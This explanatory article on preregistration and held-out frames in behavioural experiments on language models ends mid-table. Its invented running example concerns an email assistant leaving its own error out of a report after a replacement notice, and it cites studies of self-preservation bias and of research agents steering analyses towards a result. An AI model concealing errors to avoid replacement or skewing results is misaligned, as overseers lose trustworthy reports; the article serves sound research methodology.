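# Held-Out Frames in Behavioural Experiments on Language Models: Locking the Main Study Before Opening the Rest

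## What a behavioural experiment on a language model is, and what a frame is

A behavioural experiment on a language model measures how the model acts in a described situation. Researchers write a prompt (the text the model receives), change one thing in it, and count how often the output changes. Most tasks, such as gambles, bargaining games and moral dilemmas, come from psychology and economics. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces the method to the use of models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Researchers have since begun to study the models' behaviour for its own sake, because models now negotiate and make transactions on people's behalf.

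Every behavioural experiment on a language model takes place inside some scenario, and the effect it finds may be specific to that scenario. A model that conceals a mistake in the role of an office assistant might report the same mistake in the role of a hospital scheduler. Held-out frames guard against mistaking the first result for a general one. Researchers fix and register their main experiment in one scenario, leave other scenarios, prompts and models unused until they have recorded its result, and then use them once. No paper seems to set out this whole procedure under one name. Its parts come from preregistration (a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before data collection), the held-out test sets of machine learning, and recent preregistered studies of language models.

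### From a prompt to a difference in rates

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) describes a simple example. The prompts describe something at risk, such as 600 people in an outbreak. A safe option saves one third of it for certain, and a gamble saves either everything or nothing. One condition states what each option saves, and the other states what each option loses. The model replies with a single letter, A or B.

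One reply settles little, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore ran each version of each prompt 30 times, in fresh conversations and at a temperature that lets the runs differ, and they shuffled which letter stood for the safe option. The result for a condition is then a rate. If the model takes the action of interest in x of T runs, the estimated rate is x/T, and the effect is a difference between two rates:

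effect = x₁/T₁ − x₀/T₀

where 1 marks one condition (usually the treatment) and 0 the other (usually the control). For GPT-4.1, with nothing to read beyond the scenario, the safe option took 100% of the choices under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording, a gap of 62 percentage points. Across the six models the gaps ran from 27 to 79 points.

In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) note that such a rate depends on the model, the game, the story around it, the prompt template and the sampling settings. More runs reduce the uncertainty about one combination of these, but not about any other. Chandramouli and Gernand likewise note that their confidence intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated runs on the same prompts and leave out uncertainty about new scenarios.

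### Two senses of "frame"

In the phrase "held-out frame", a *frame* is the scenario in which researchers place the model, with its role, setting and story. In the study of human choice, the word usually refers to gain or loss wording. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people tend to take the sure option when a problem presents its outcomes as gains, and to gamble when it presents the same outcomes as losses. A change of presentation that is itself the treatment, as in that study, is a *framing manipulation*, and researchers apply it within a frame.

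In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) manipulated framing by using two wordings of one frame, a vote in which every living human must choose A or B. The first wording states that whoever chooses A survives, and that whoever chooses B dies if less than half of the people choose B. The second states that those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and that everyone survives if more than half choose B. The outcomes are the same except at an exact tie, which the second wording leaves undefined. Wang and Zhang gave each wording to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times per model, for a total of 3,280 responses. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 responses to the first wording (4.3%) and 1,128 of 1,640 to the second (68.8%).

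The rewording made a difference of 64.5 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The cause is less clear. The wordings contrast one's own survival with everyone's, which is not strictly a contrast between gain and loss. The first also states that A is safe, whereas the second leaves the model to work this out. An exploratory breakdown is consistent with this extra step mattering. Under the second wording, B took 81.1% of the responses without a visible reasoning trace and 25.4% of those with one, though the two figures may come from different models. The models also differed in how they reacted. The Mistral family went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek went from 25% to 35%, a change that the paper's test could not distinguish from noise.

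The scoring rule can also change the result considerably. Wang and Zhang sorted every reply into A, B or non-compliant, and kept the non-compliant replies (98 under the first wording, 166 under the second) in the denominator. Without them, the two rates would be 4.5% and 76.5%, and the effect 72 points. The choice matters even more for the Claude family under the second wording, which gave 200 replies of B, none of A and 80 non-compliant ones. Its rate is 71.4% with the non-compliant replies in the denominator and 100% without them. Neither rule is wrong, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the counts can choose the one that gives the larger effect.

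Strict gain-loss rewording also affects models' answers in less artificial tasks. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares advice on high-stakes questions that state the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed category in 2,153 of 6,644 matched groups (32.41%), most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

Frames in the scenario sense move behaviour by another route, with no treatment at all. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same stages, types of action and limits on resources, and told them as a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. The models talked to characters most in the outbreak, read documents most in the computer fault and ran tests most in the theft. For these three actions the story explained 5 to 31 times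 as much of the variance as the personality that the prompt assigned to the model. An older case is more extreme. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, set four games in five social situations. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if neither does, GPT-4 cooperated in 0 of 300 runs between two company heads and in 296 of 300 between two friends. (Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed these counts from published charts, so they are approximate.)

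Such results do not yet show that a treatment's effect differs between frames. A hospital story might raise the rate of some behaviour equally with and without the treatment, leaving the difference between the two rates unchanged. For a finding to generalise, that difference has to carry over to other frames. The pattern of results sometimes does carry over. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the qualitative findings from abstract games stayed the same when the games were recast as a chief executive's financial decisions.

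Chandramouli and Gernand found a case where the difference did not carry over. They let models open a few cards of further information before choosing. After two cards, GPT-4.1's gain-loss gap across four topics had shrunk to 11 points, and nearly all of what remained came from the outbreak topic, in the version that states how many people will die. Without that topic the gap was 0 to 1 point. Someone who had tested only the outbreak would therefore have reported a substantial framing effect that was almost absent for the storm and the wildfire.

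None of this vocabulary is standard. Chandramouli and Gernand call the gain or loss wording the frame and the story the scenario; Lorè and Heydari call the story "contextual framing", and Wang, Lester and Srivastava call it narrative. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on game theory, uses "framing manipulations" for adding explicit payoffs, reordering the options and removing context. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), use "frame" for an interpretive stance, such as an instruction that directs the model towards contradictions between two sentences. A reader who sees "the effect held across frames" in a paper has to check which of these the experiment varied.

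### A running example: the replacement notice

Doubts about the scenario matter most for claims about what models do when their own survival is at stake. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible". They rated none of the 19 highly for external validity, the degree to which findings apply outside the experimental setting. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gives one reason for these doubts. In its small simulation, GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt, but in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Both figures are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials, so the size of the drop deserves little trust.

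Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) handled wording better in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrades in two roles, as the system facing replacement and as its proposed successor, and counted how often a model favoured the old system in the first role and the new one in the second. The rate was above 40% for most models and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 3.5%. They generated a thousand scenarios from large pools of phrasings, so one odd sentence is unlikely to have produced the result. But the decision in every scenario is whether to replace a piece of software.

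The running example is an invented experiment on the same theme. Nobody has run it, and every number attached to it is invented as well. The model is an office email assistant. Its prompt contains a week of correspondence, in which the assistant gave a client the wrong delivery date, and asks for a report on the week to the office manager. In the treatment condition the prompt also contains a notice that another system will replace the assistant on Monday. The control condition has a notice of similar length about a new calendar format. The outcome is the share of reports that leave the error out. (The replacement notice is a manipulation but not a framing manipulation, since it adds a fact and does not redescribe one.)

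Five other frames keep the notice, the error and the report, and change the story around them.

| Frame | The model's job | The error to report |
|---|---|---|
| Office email assistant | Answers clients' messages | A wrong delivery date |
| Hospital rota | Assigns nurses to shifts | A night shift with nobody on it |
| Software maintenance | Installs updates | An update that failed on one server |
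| School timetable | Assigns rooms to classes | Two classes in one room |
| Warehouse | Keeps the stock records | A miscounted pallet |
| Travel desk | Books journeys for staff | A hotel room for the wrong night |

The researchers in the example also hypothesise that the notice leads the model to state concern about its continuation, and that this concern leads to the omission. This is a *pathway claim*, and the stated concern is its *mediator*, the intermediate step that they measure. A difference in omission rates does not by itself establish the pathway claim.

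### The terms of the procedure

The office is the *primary frame*, where the researchers run their confirmatory experiment. *Confirmatory* work tests a prediction using rules fixed before anyone saw the data. *Exploratory* work looks for patterns without such rules, and its findings are hypotheses to test later. Vaccaro wants researchers to declare in advance which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, because the same number deserves more trust when it comes from a confirmatory analysis.

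A *development frame* is one whose results the researchers saw while they were still changing the design. The office may well also be a development frame, if they tried out their prompts there before the main experiment. In that case, the confirmatory result must come from new runs. Even then, readers could reasonably suspect that the researchers chose the *wording*, the particular text of the prompt, because it gave a large effect. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points between paraphrases of the same scenarios, depending on the model.

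The hospital, the software team, the school, the warehouse and the travel desk are *secondary frames*, which stay closed until the researchers have recorded the primary result. They are *held-out* as long as nobody has used them to make a design decision, and wordings and models can be held-out in the same sense. Closed frames can serve as a test set. Vaccaro notes that behavioural experiments often lack the protection that test sets give machine learning, since there is no test set to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation".

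*Locking* means fixing the hypotheses, prompts, models, scoring and decision rules in a dated record that nobody can change unnoticed. For its fourth study, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) documents a plan with a registry timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. *Opening* a held-out frame, wording or model means collecting or reading the first model outputs for it. Even a single trial run to check that the hospital prompt works opens the hospital frame, because anything the researchers change afterwards may reflect how they saw the model behave.

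Some of these terms have alternatives in other work. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), for instance, proposes a rule that selects a "confirmatory model" from an "eligible-model set". The confirmatory model has the same role there as the primary frame has here.

The procedure tests whether the replacement notice really changes how often the model leaves out the error when it works as an office email assistant. Even if it does, the effect may not hold outside the office, so the procedure tests that too.

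## How retuning produces a result that does not generalise

*Retuning* means changing prompts, settings, models or scoring after seeing results, in a way that favours the hoped-for effect. It can be unintentional. Suppose a researcher tests the replacement notice, finds no difference in omissions, and concludes that the notice was too vague for the model to take seriously. That is a sensible reason to rewrite the notice, but she would probably have kept the vague version if it had produced the effect.

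### The choices open to a researcher

Vaccaro lists about thirty choices of this kind, from the model family to the treatment of refusals. Six of them come up in almost any behavioural experiment, and the table gives an invented example of each for the office assistant.

| Choice | Reasonable first decision | Reasonable change after a disappointing result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The notice says that a new system starts on Monday | The notice adds that the change is permanent |
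| Model | The newest model from one company | An older model that more offices use |
| Temperature | The provider's default | Zero, to reduce noise |
| Retries | A refusal to write the report counts as no omission | The researchers ask again until the model writes a report |
| Parsing | A program searches the report for the wrong date | A second model judges whether the report admits the error |
| Outcome measure | The report leaves the error out | The report leaves the error out or plays it down |

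Every change in the last column has a reasonable justification, so a researcher can retune without noticing. Six choices with two options each give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the experiment, and readers normally see only one. Vaccaro points out that a paper can report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researchers also tried Claude and Gemini. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) reports a similar complaint, that studies omit the number and history of failed prompts.

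The title of that paper alludes to *p-hacking*, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below a threshold, usually 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present anything as significant. In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), Gelman and Loken showed that the problem can arise without bad faith. A researcher who states a hypothesis in advance and runs only one analysis may still, in effect, have made many comparisons, because different data would have led her to a different and equally defensible analysis.

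Vaccaro also cites the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, which repeated published psychology studies. Of the repeats, 36% gave significant results, against 97% of the originals, and the effects were about half as large. Flexible analysis was only one cause, since small samples and journals' preference for positive results also produce such gaps. The cause is clearer in individual cases, such as that of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* describes how its researchers frequently re-sliced their data until something significant appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of the laboratory's papers.

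Replication exposed many of the weak results in psychology because each repeat used new participants. Repeating an experiment on a language model usually means sending the same prompt to the same model, which is a much weaker test.

### The four parts of an observed effect

The weakness is easiest to see if one writes the observed effect as a sum. Let d be the difference between the treatment and control rates, for one model, in one frame, with one wording:

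d = S + F + W + e

- S is the shared effect, the average effect of the manipulation over all the frames and wordings that the claim covers.
- F is the frame-specific part, the amount by which the average effect in this frame departs from S.
- W is the wording-specific part, the amount by which this wording departs from the average for its frame.
- e is sampling noise, the difference between the observed effect and the effect that endless runs of the same prompt would give.

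F and W average zero by definition over the frames and wordings the researchers have in mind, so their sizes depend on which frames and wordings those are. A claim about several models would need another term for the model.

Of the four parts, only e changes when somebody runs the same prompt again. With T runs in each condition and true rates p₁ and p₀, its standard deviation is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/T + p₀(1 − p₀)/T]

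When both rates are near 50%, this is 7.1 percentage points with 100 runs per condition and 0.7 with 10,000. F and W do not depend on T.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the replacement notice has a shared effect of 4 points, the office adds 6, the tuned wording adds 9, and luck adds 3, so the researchers observe 22 points. The effect a second team should expect depends on how much of the experiment it changes.

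| What the second team runs | Parts that remain | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, fresh runs | S + F + W | 19 points |
| A newly written notice in the office | S + F | 10 points |
| A newly written notice in a new frame | S | 4 points |

These figures are averages, because each new notice and each new frame adds its own specific effect. Estimating how much the effect varies between frames therefore requires several frames. The team that reuses the published prompt will find about 19 points and report a successful replication, although most of those points are specific to the office and to one piece of text.

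*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* reports a stable wrong answer. The answer is a single rate rather than a difference between two rates, but the same logic applies. Models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. Public language models did not yet exist, so the correct share of AI-written reviews is presumably zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written in all eight set-ups that presented one review at a time, including one that asked it to consider signs of AI writing. With ten reviews in each prompt, it labelled 13%, 13% and 11% as AI-written under three different sampling settings. A researcher who had settled on batches of ten could have kept finding AI-written reviews on every rerun.

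### The arithmetic of selection

Retuning can pick out lucky noise or a peculiar wording. Fresh runs expose the noise and leave the wording alone.

Take noise by itself. The notice has no effect in any wording, and the researchers test twenty wordings independently at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

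If the test is two-sided and only an increase in omissions counts as a success, each test has a 2.5% chance of a false success, and the overall chance of at least one falls to 40%. The overall chance also falls if the tests are not fully independent, for instance if they share a control group. In any of these cases, rerunning the winning prompt is a good check, because a prompt with no effect has only the usual small chance of passing again.

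Now suppose the n wordings really differ, with effects in the office that follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the researchers measure each effect precisely. If they keep the wording with the largest effect, the expected inflation is 5 points times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Wordings tried | Expected largest draw | Inflation |
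|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points |

The best of twenty wordings thus shows an effect of about 9 points, although the average effect is zero. With 2,000 fresh runs per condition, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the effect is almost six standard errors above zero. The tiny p-value is correct, because this particular notice does raise the omission rate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that replacement notices in general raise it.

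Taking more runs while tuning makes this problem worse, because a careful researcher with a large budget is more likely to choose a wording whose peculiar effect replicates. If each estimate contains noise with standard deviation s, the winner's expected inflation is 1.87 × √(25 + s²), where 25 is the variance of the wordings' own effects. A fraction 25/(25 + s²) of that inflation comes from the wording, and the rest is noise. With 100 runs per condition, the winner looks 16 points better than average, but only 5 of those points remain when it is rerun. With 2,000 runs, it looks 10 points better and 9 remain.

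Five points is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases also moved the gain-loss gap, in some cases by much more, though some of that spread is noise. In practice, people usually revise one notice until it works rather than write twenty and keep the best. This usually takes fewer attempts and pushes the estimate in the same direction. The same arithmetic applies to frames. If effects vary between frames by the same 5 points, researchers who try all six frames of the running example and build the main study around the strongest would add another 6 points.

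### What 2,430 versions of one experiment look like

Vaccaro simulated such a search for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. For each she computed an anchoring index, where zero means no effect and a positive value means the anchor pulled the estimates towards it. Human studies typically find an index of 0.3 to 0.6.

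The indices ran from negative values, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.0. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. She could even report consistent anchoring in three models from different families, which would seem to confirm the finding. Vaccaro calls this an "illusion of robustness", because the three models may come from a larger set in which most results disagree. Nine models give 84 possible sets of three, so it is easy to find one in which the results agree.

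Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Noise alone would put some distance between the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates, and real differences between models and questions also account for some of the variation. The range therefore shows how far off a selective report could be, but is little guide to what a typical specification would produce.

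Some effects survive a search of this size. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* put three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies survey to six models under 600 specifications. The gap between simulated supporters of the two parties had the expected sign in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications for the three questions. Its size was less stable. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for about 2.5 times as much of the variance as the choice of model, while on the other two questions the model mattered most. In the sum above, a large S keeps its sign whatever wording the researchers choose, and the risk of a result that does not generalise is greatest for effects no larger than the spread of F and W.

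### The evidence from text annotation

The largest body of evidence on retuning comes from a related use of language models, in which social scientists have models label texts, for example as left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting 13 million labels and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

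At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases.

The 94.4% is less surprising than it sounds, since each task offered at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false success 99% of the time. The error rate without any selection is more worrying. A single model, averaged over its prompts, found a significant difference where the human labels had none in 26% to 33% of cases, five or more times the nominal 5%. Baumann and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so sampling noise in the replies cannot be the main reason. The labelling errors were probably systematic, more frequent in one group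 of texts than in the other, and a rerun would reproduce them. (Some of the supposed nulls may be real differences that the human labels were too few to detect, which would make the true error rate somewhat lower.)

Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones made fewer errors. But newer work also finds that results depend on the choice of model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models use one rubric to score how exposed the same job tasks are to AI. The average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. In analyses using these scores, effects on individuals differed by a factor of 2.4, and an estimate for counties went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant.

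One advantage of annotation over behavioural experiments is that people can label the texts themselves. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels and no model brought the false positive rate down to around 10%. In the office experiment, the researchers could check by hand whether each report omits the error, but they have no known answer against which to check the effect of the notice.

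### Research agents that do the searching

Researchers now also hand whole analyses to AI agents, which can try far more versions than a person would. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* states that such systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. It cites two works for this, one of which is narrower. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. Both systems choose which experiments to report by an internal score. Without any user asking for it, this score favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. However, neither system used test data in training, and Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics.

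Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tracked how a bias developed. They gave agents the same survey data, the same question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and a prompt stating that the agent was either for or against immigration. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one of the hundred to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the final choice of model widened the gap further. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, the two groups still disagreed in the expected directions.

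The agents searched because their instructions told them to try a hundred models and select one, but the direction of the search was spontaneous in the sense that nobody asked for a particular result. Little of this was apparent from the reports, since 86% of the analyses, across four research questions, passed another AI's review for major errors. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

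Other studies found less bias. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), an explicit instruction to pick the defensible result closest to the hypothesis barely moved the estimates of two coding agents, although it did change the verdict that one of them, Claude Code, drew from its estimates. Miao's agents may have strayed further because they had ten rounds to react to earlier results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the opposite tendency, though from only two case studies. Its agents started with marketable claims but gave them up for negative results, whereas seven of 11 people surveyed had expected them to p-hack or cherry-pick. None of this work had agents tune the prompts of a behavioural experiment, though that involves similar steps of trying a version, looking at the result and deciding what to try next.

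How often agents search on their own initiative is thus unsettled, but there is no dispute that they reduce the work of searching. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), on agents that help run randomised product tests, notes that analysts' working hours no longer limit the number of comparisons. Its team now audits finished sessions for signs of a search for significance. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) lets the agents search, logs what they try, and then evaluates the result on data not used in the search, which serves a similar purpose to a held-out frame.

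### Whether cheap experiments need registration at all

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning draw the opposite conclusion from the low cost of running experiments. As Vaccaro presents their argument, preregistration suits traditional experiments, whose high fixed costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering.

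Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register. At Horton and colleagues' prices, twenty wordings cost $20 and take ten minutes, and all 2,430 anchoring specifications would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. The expense of recruiting people used to slow such a search, and a registered plan can now do so instead. She compares this to reviews of published research, where reanalysis costs almost nothing but researchers still widely endorse registration because reviewers have so much freedom to choose which studies to include.

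Rerunning published code reproduces one path and does not reveal the paths that the researchers abandoned. Vaccaro makes this point against the proposal that open code is a sufficient safeguard, and it also applies if someone defends the objection by saying that anyone who doubts a one-dollar experiment can repeat it. Writing twenty new notices for another $20 would expose the inflated 9 points, but Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will do this. A sceptic who chooses the new notices after seeing how they perform can also retune, in the other direction.

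Registration alone does not solve this problem either, because researchers can test many versions first and then register the one that did best. Vaccaro acknowledges this weakness, and her registration template addresses it by asking for the history of pilot tests. Readers can then see that selection took place, but disclosing it does not correct the result. If the researchers register the best of their twenty notices and run it exactly as promised, they will find about 9 points again. To learn whether the effect comes from the notice itself, they need wordings and frames that played no part in choosing it.

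## Locking the primary experiment

Locking stops retuning at a known point, although it does not undo earlier tuning. The primary result therefore comes from a single experiment that the researchers described before they ran it.

### What the record has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments on AI agents. It covers the hypotheses, outcomes and tests that any psychology registration would contain, and the choices that arise only with models. Another researcher should be able to recreate the experimental conditions from the completed template.

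The hypothesis needs a direction, such as "the notice raises the share of reports that leave the error out". "The notice affects honesty" is hard to refute, because more omissions, fewer omissions or a change of tone would all fit it. The hypothesis also needs a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that researchers would care about, because with enough runs even a one-point difference becomes statistically significant. *What Does a Harness Repair?* uses a margin of five points. It studies automated searches for a better harness, which is everything around a model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and parsers. One test compares each harness with the strategy of always giving the most common answer. The harness is "above" that strategy if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above +5 points, "at" it if the interval lies between −5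 and +5, and "below" it if the interval lies under −5. Any other interval is inconclusive, so nobody can present an imprecise result as evidence of no difference. Vaccaro points out that researchers who dislike significance tests can instead register an estimate with its interval or a prediction with its error measure.

It is safest to lock the complete, exact text of every request, including system messages and worked examples. A template is not enough, because the software that fills in its blanks can make mistakes. In the project that led to *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the program that called the model included each question's correct answer as an earlier message in the conversation. Repeating the experiment did not expose the fault, because every call contained it. The team found it by checking the inputs, for instance by comparing the length of each call with the length of the intended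 prompt.

Vaccaro asks for a dated model version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview rather than "GPT-4", and the date of access, since providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model with downloadable weights, the record should identify the exact file and any compression. The settings include temperature, random seeds, timeouts, retries and the maximum length of a reply. Even the length limit can determine a result. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together cut off practically every reply from Qwen3-14B on a set of questions about ageing. When the server stopped the reasoning after 512 tokens and allowed up to 1,500 more for the answer, about 70% of the replies contained a readable answer.

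Locking all this does not guarantee that a rerun will produce identical text. When the same study reran one model with identical requests on a different graphics card, 58% of the replies differed somewhere. The nine main conclusions that it rechecked stayed the same, so a rerun should aim to match the rates.

The sample size and the stopping rule should be locked together. A researcher who tests at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals through the planned runs, and stops as soon as the result is significant has about a 14% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

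Researchers must also record how a reply becomes a data point, including which replies are invalid, when the program tries again, and what happens to refusals. In the second of the four studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a stricter rule for reading answers reversed one of 13 verdicts. If a second model scores the replies, researchers using Vaccaro's template also record that judge's version and prompt, and a procedure for when judges disagree or refuse.

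The researchers list in advance any prompts, models or settings they will use to test robustness, and the paper reports all of them, so that nobody can report only the models that happen to agree. The secondary frames stay closed at this stage, but their names and prompts belong in the same record. Otherwise the researchers could wait to see the office result and then pick frames that resemble the office.

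The template also covers the pilot history, including how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Another part is a set of rules for staged designs, in which an early result determines a later step. Vaccaro's example is a plan to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it exceeds 90%. Such a rule only helps if the researchers follow it when it is inconvenient. The third study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* required at least 1,000 test questions for a confirmatory comparison. One set of forecasting questions had 977, so the team treated that part of the study as exploratory.

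### A locked plan for the replacement notice

The plan below is for the invented experiment, and its numbers are invented too. The attached files would hold the full texts.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The replacement notice raises the share of reports that leave the error out, compared with the calendar notice |
| Prompts | The complete text of both requests, which differ only in the notice |
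| Model and settings | One dated model version; temperature 1; a fresh conversation for each run; at most 1,500 tokens per reply |
| Sample and stopping | 2,000 runs per condition in random order; nobody calculates an omission rate before the last run |
| Refusals and failures | A refusal counts as no omission; the program repeats a call only if a technical error returns no text |
| Judge | A second dated model sees the report but not the notice, and answers whether the report admits the wrong delivery date; an unreadable verdict counts as no omission |
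| Test | The difference between the two omission rates, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Smallest effect of interest | 5 percentage points |
| Decision rule | Supported if the whole interval lies above 5 points; no effect of interest if it lies wholly below 5; otherwise inconclusive |
| Pilot history | Twenty notices in the office on the same model, 100 runs per condition for each; the researchers kept the notice with the largest effect; no pilot run enters the test |
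| Secondary frames | Hospital rota, software maintenance, school timetable, warehouse, travel desk; prompts attached; no model has received them |
| Deviations | A dated log; a change to the requests, the set of completed runs, the scoring or the analysis makes the primary result exploratory |

The researchers can calculate what effects this plan can detect, and should do so before locking it. With both rates near 50%, the standard error is 1.58 points, so the interval extends 1.96 × 1.58 = 3.1 points on either side of the estimate. The observed difference must therefore exceed 8.1 points to support the hypothesis. If the true effect of this notice in the office is 10 points, that will happen about 88% of the time. If it is 7 points, it will happen only about 24% of the time, and most of the other outcomes will be inconclusive. A team that considers 7 points important therefore needs more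 runs. The pilot's estimate is inflated, so it is a poor guide to the true effect when choosing the number of runs.

### Keeping pilot data out of the test

Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, gives a clear example of how to treat a pilot. He studied AMALIA, a language model that Portugal built with public money and released in July 2026. Social scientists might use it to label texts, so he asked whether it recognises moral judgements about authority as the relevant psychological theory defines them.

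AMALIA labelled each text in two ways. In one, it received the whole definition and gave a single answer. In the other, it answered separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text judges the conduct of someone in power, and a fixed logical rule combined the answers. Pita scored both sets of labels against those of human coders using F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and subtracted the yes-or-no score from the whole-definition score. A large gap suggests that the model uses something other than the theory's criteria to choose its labels.

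He developed his hypotheses on 300 pilot texts. He then deposited the plan on Zenodo, a public research archive, before any model had labelled the remaining 448 texts. In the plan, he named the pilot as the source of the hypotheses and defined a gap of 0.10 or more as open and one below 0.05 as closed.

His main hypothesis was that the gap would exceed the threshold with both Portuguese and English instructions. On the 448 new texts, the gap was 0.358 with Portuguese instructions and 0.436 with English ones, and both confidence intervals lay far above the threshold. He also predicted a smaller gap with Portuguese instructions, and required the confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. The difference was 0.078, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.163, so the result did not meet this requirement.

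The pilot scores imply a difference of about 0.17, more than twice the difference on the new texts. On all 748 texts, the difference was 0.116. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of texts, as intervals usually do, it would run from about 0.05 to 0.18 on the full set. Including the pilot texts in the test would then have turned a failed prediction into a successful one. Two exploratory measures also shrank between the pilot and the new texts. The share of certain false positives that rested on superficial cues fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of errors with poorly grounded evidence fell from 76% to 54%. Selection is one likely reason, but the pilot texts were a deliberately balanced subset, so a different mix of texts may explain part of the change.

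The new texts came from the same collection as the pilot texts, and the prompts stayed the same. The separation therefore guards against peculiarities of the 300 texts but not of the prompts' wording. The plan for the replacement notice guards against even less, because its new runs reuse the same week of correspondence. The researchers could improve the plan by writing several new weeks of correspondence for the main experiment.

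Pilots are also a legitimate way to set the sample size. Before the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a pilot of 12 searches showed that results varied too much between searches for the precision the team wanted. The team therefore ran five searches per condition and described its statements about the search as indicative only. The same pilot led the team to add a hypothesis, although under the pilot's rules its results were not supposed to change the hypotheses. The team disclosed this in the registration, so readers can trust the added comparison less than the three that came before the pilot.

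### Proving when the plan existed

A plan protects against retuning only if it is older than the results, and outsiders may want more than the researchers' word for that.

| Form of record | What an outsider can check | What the outsider cannot check |
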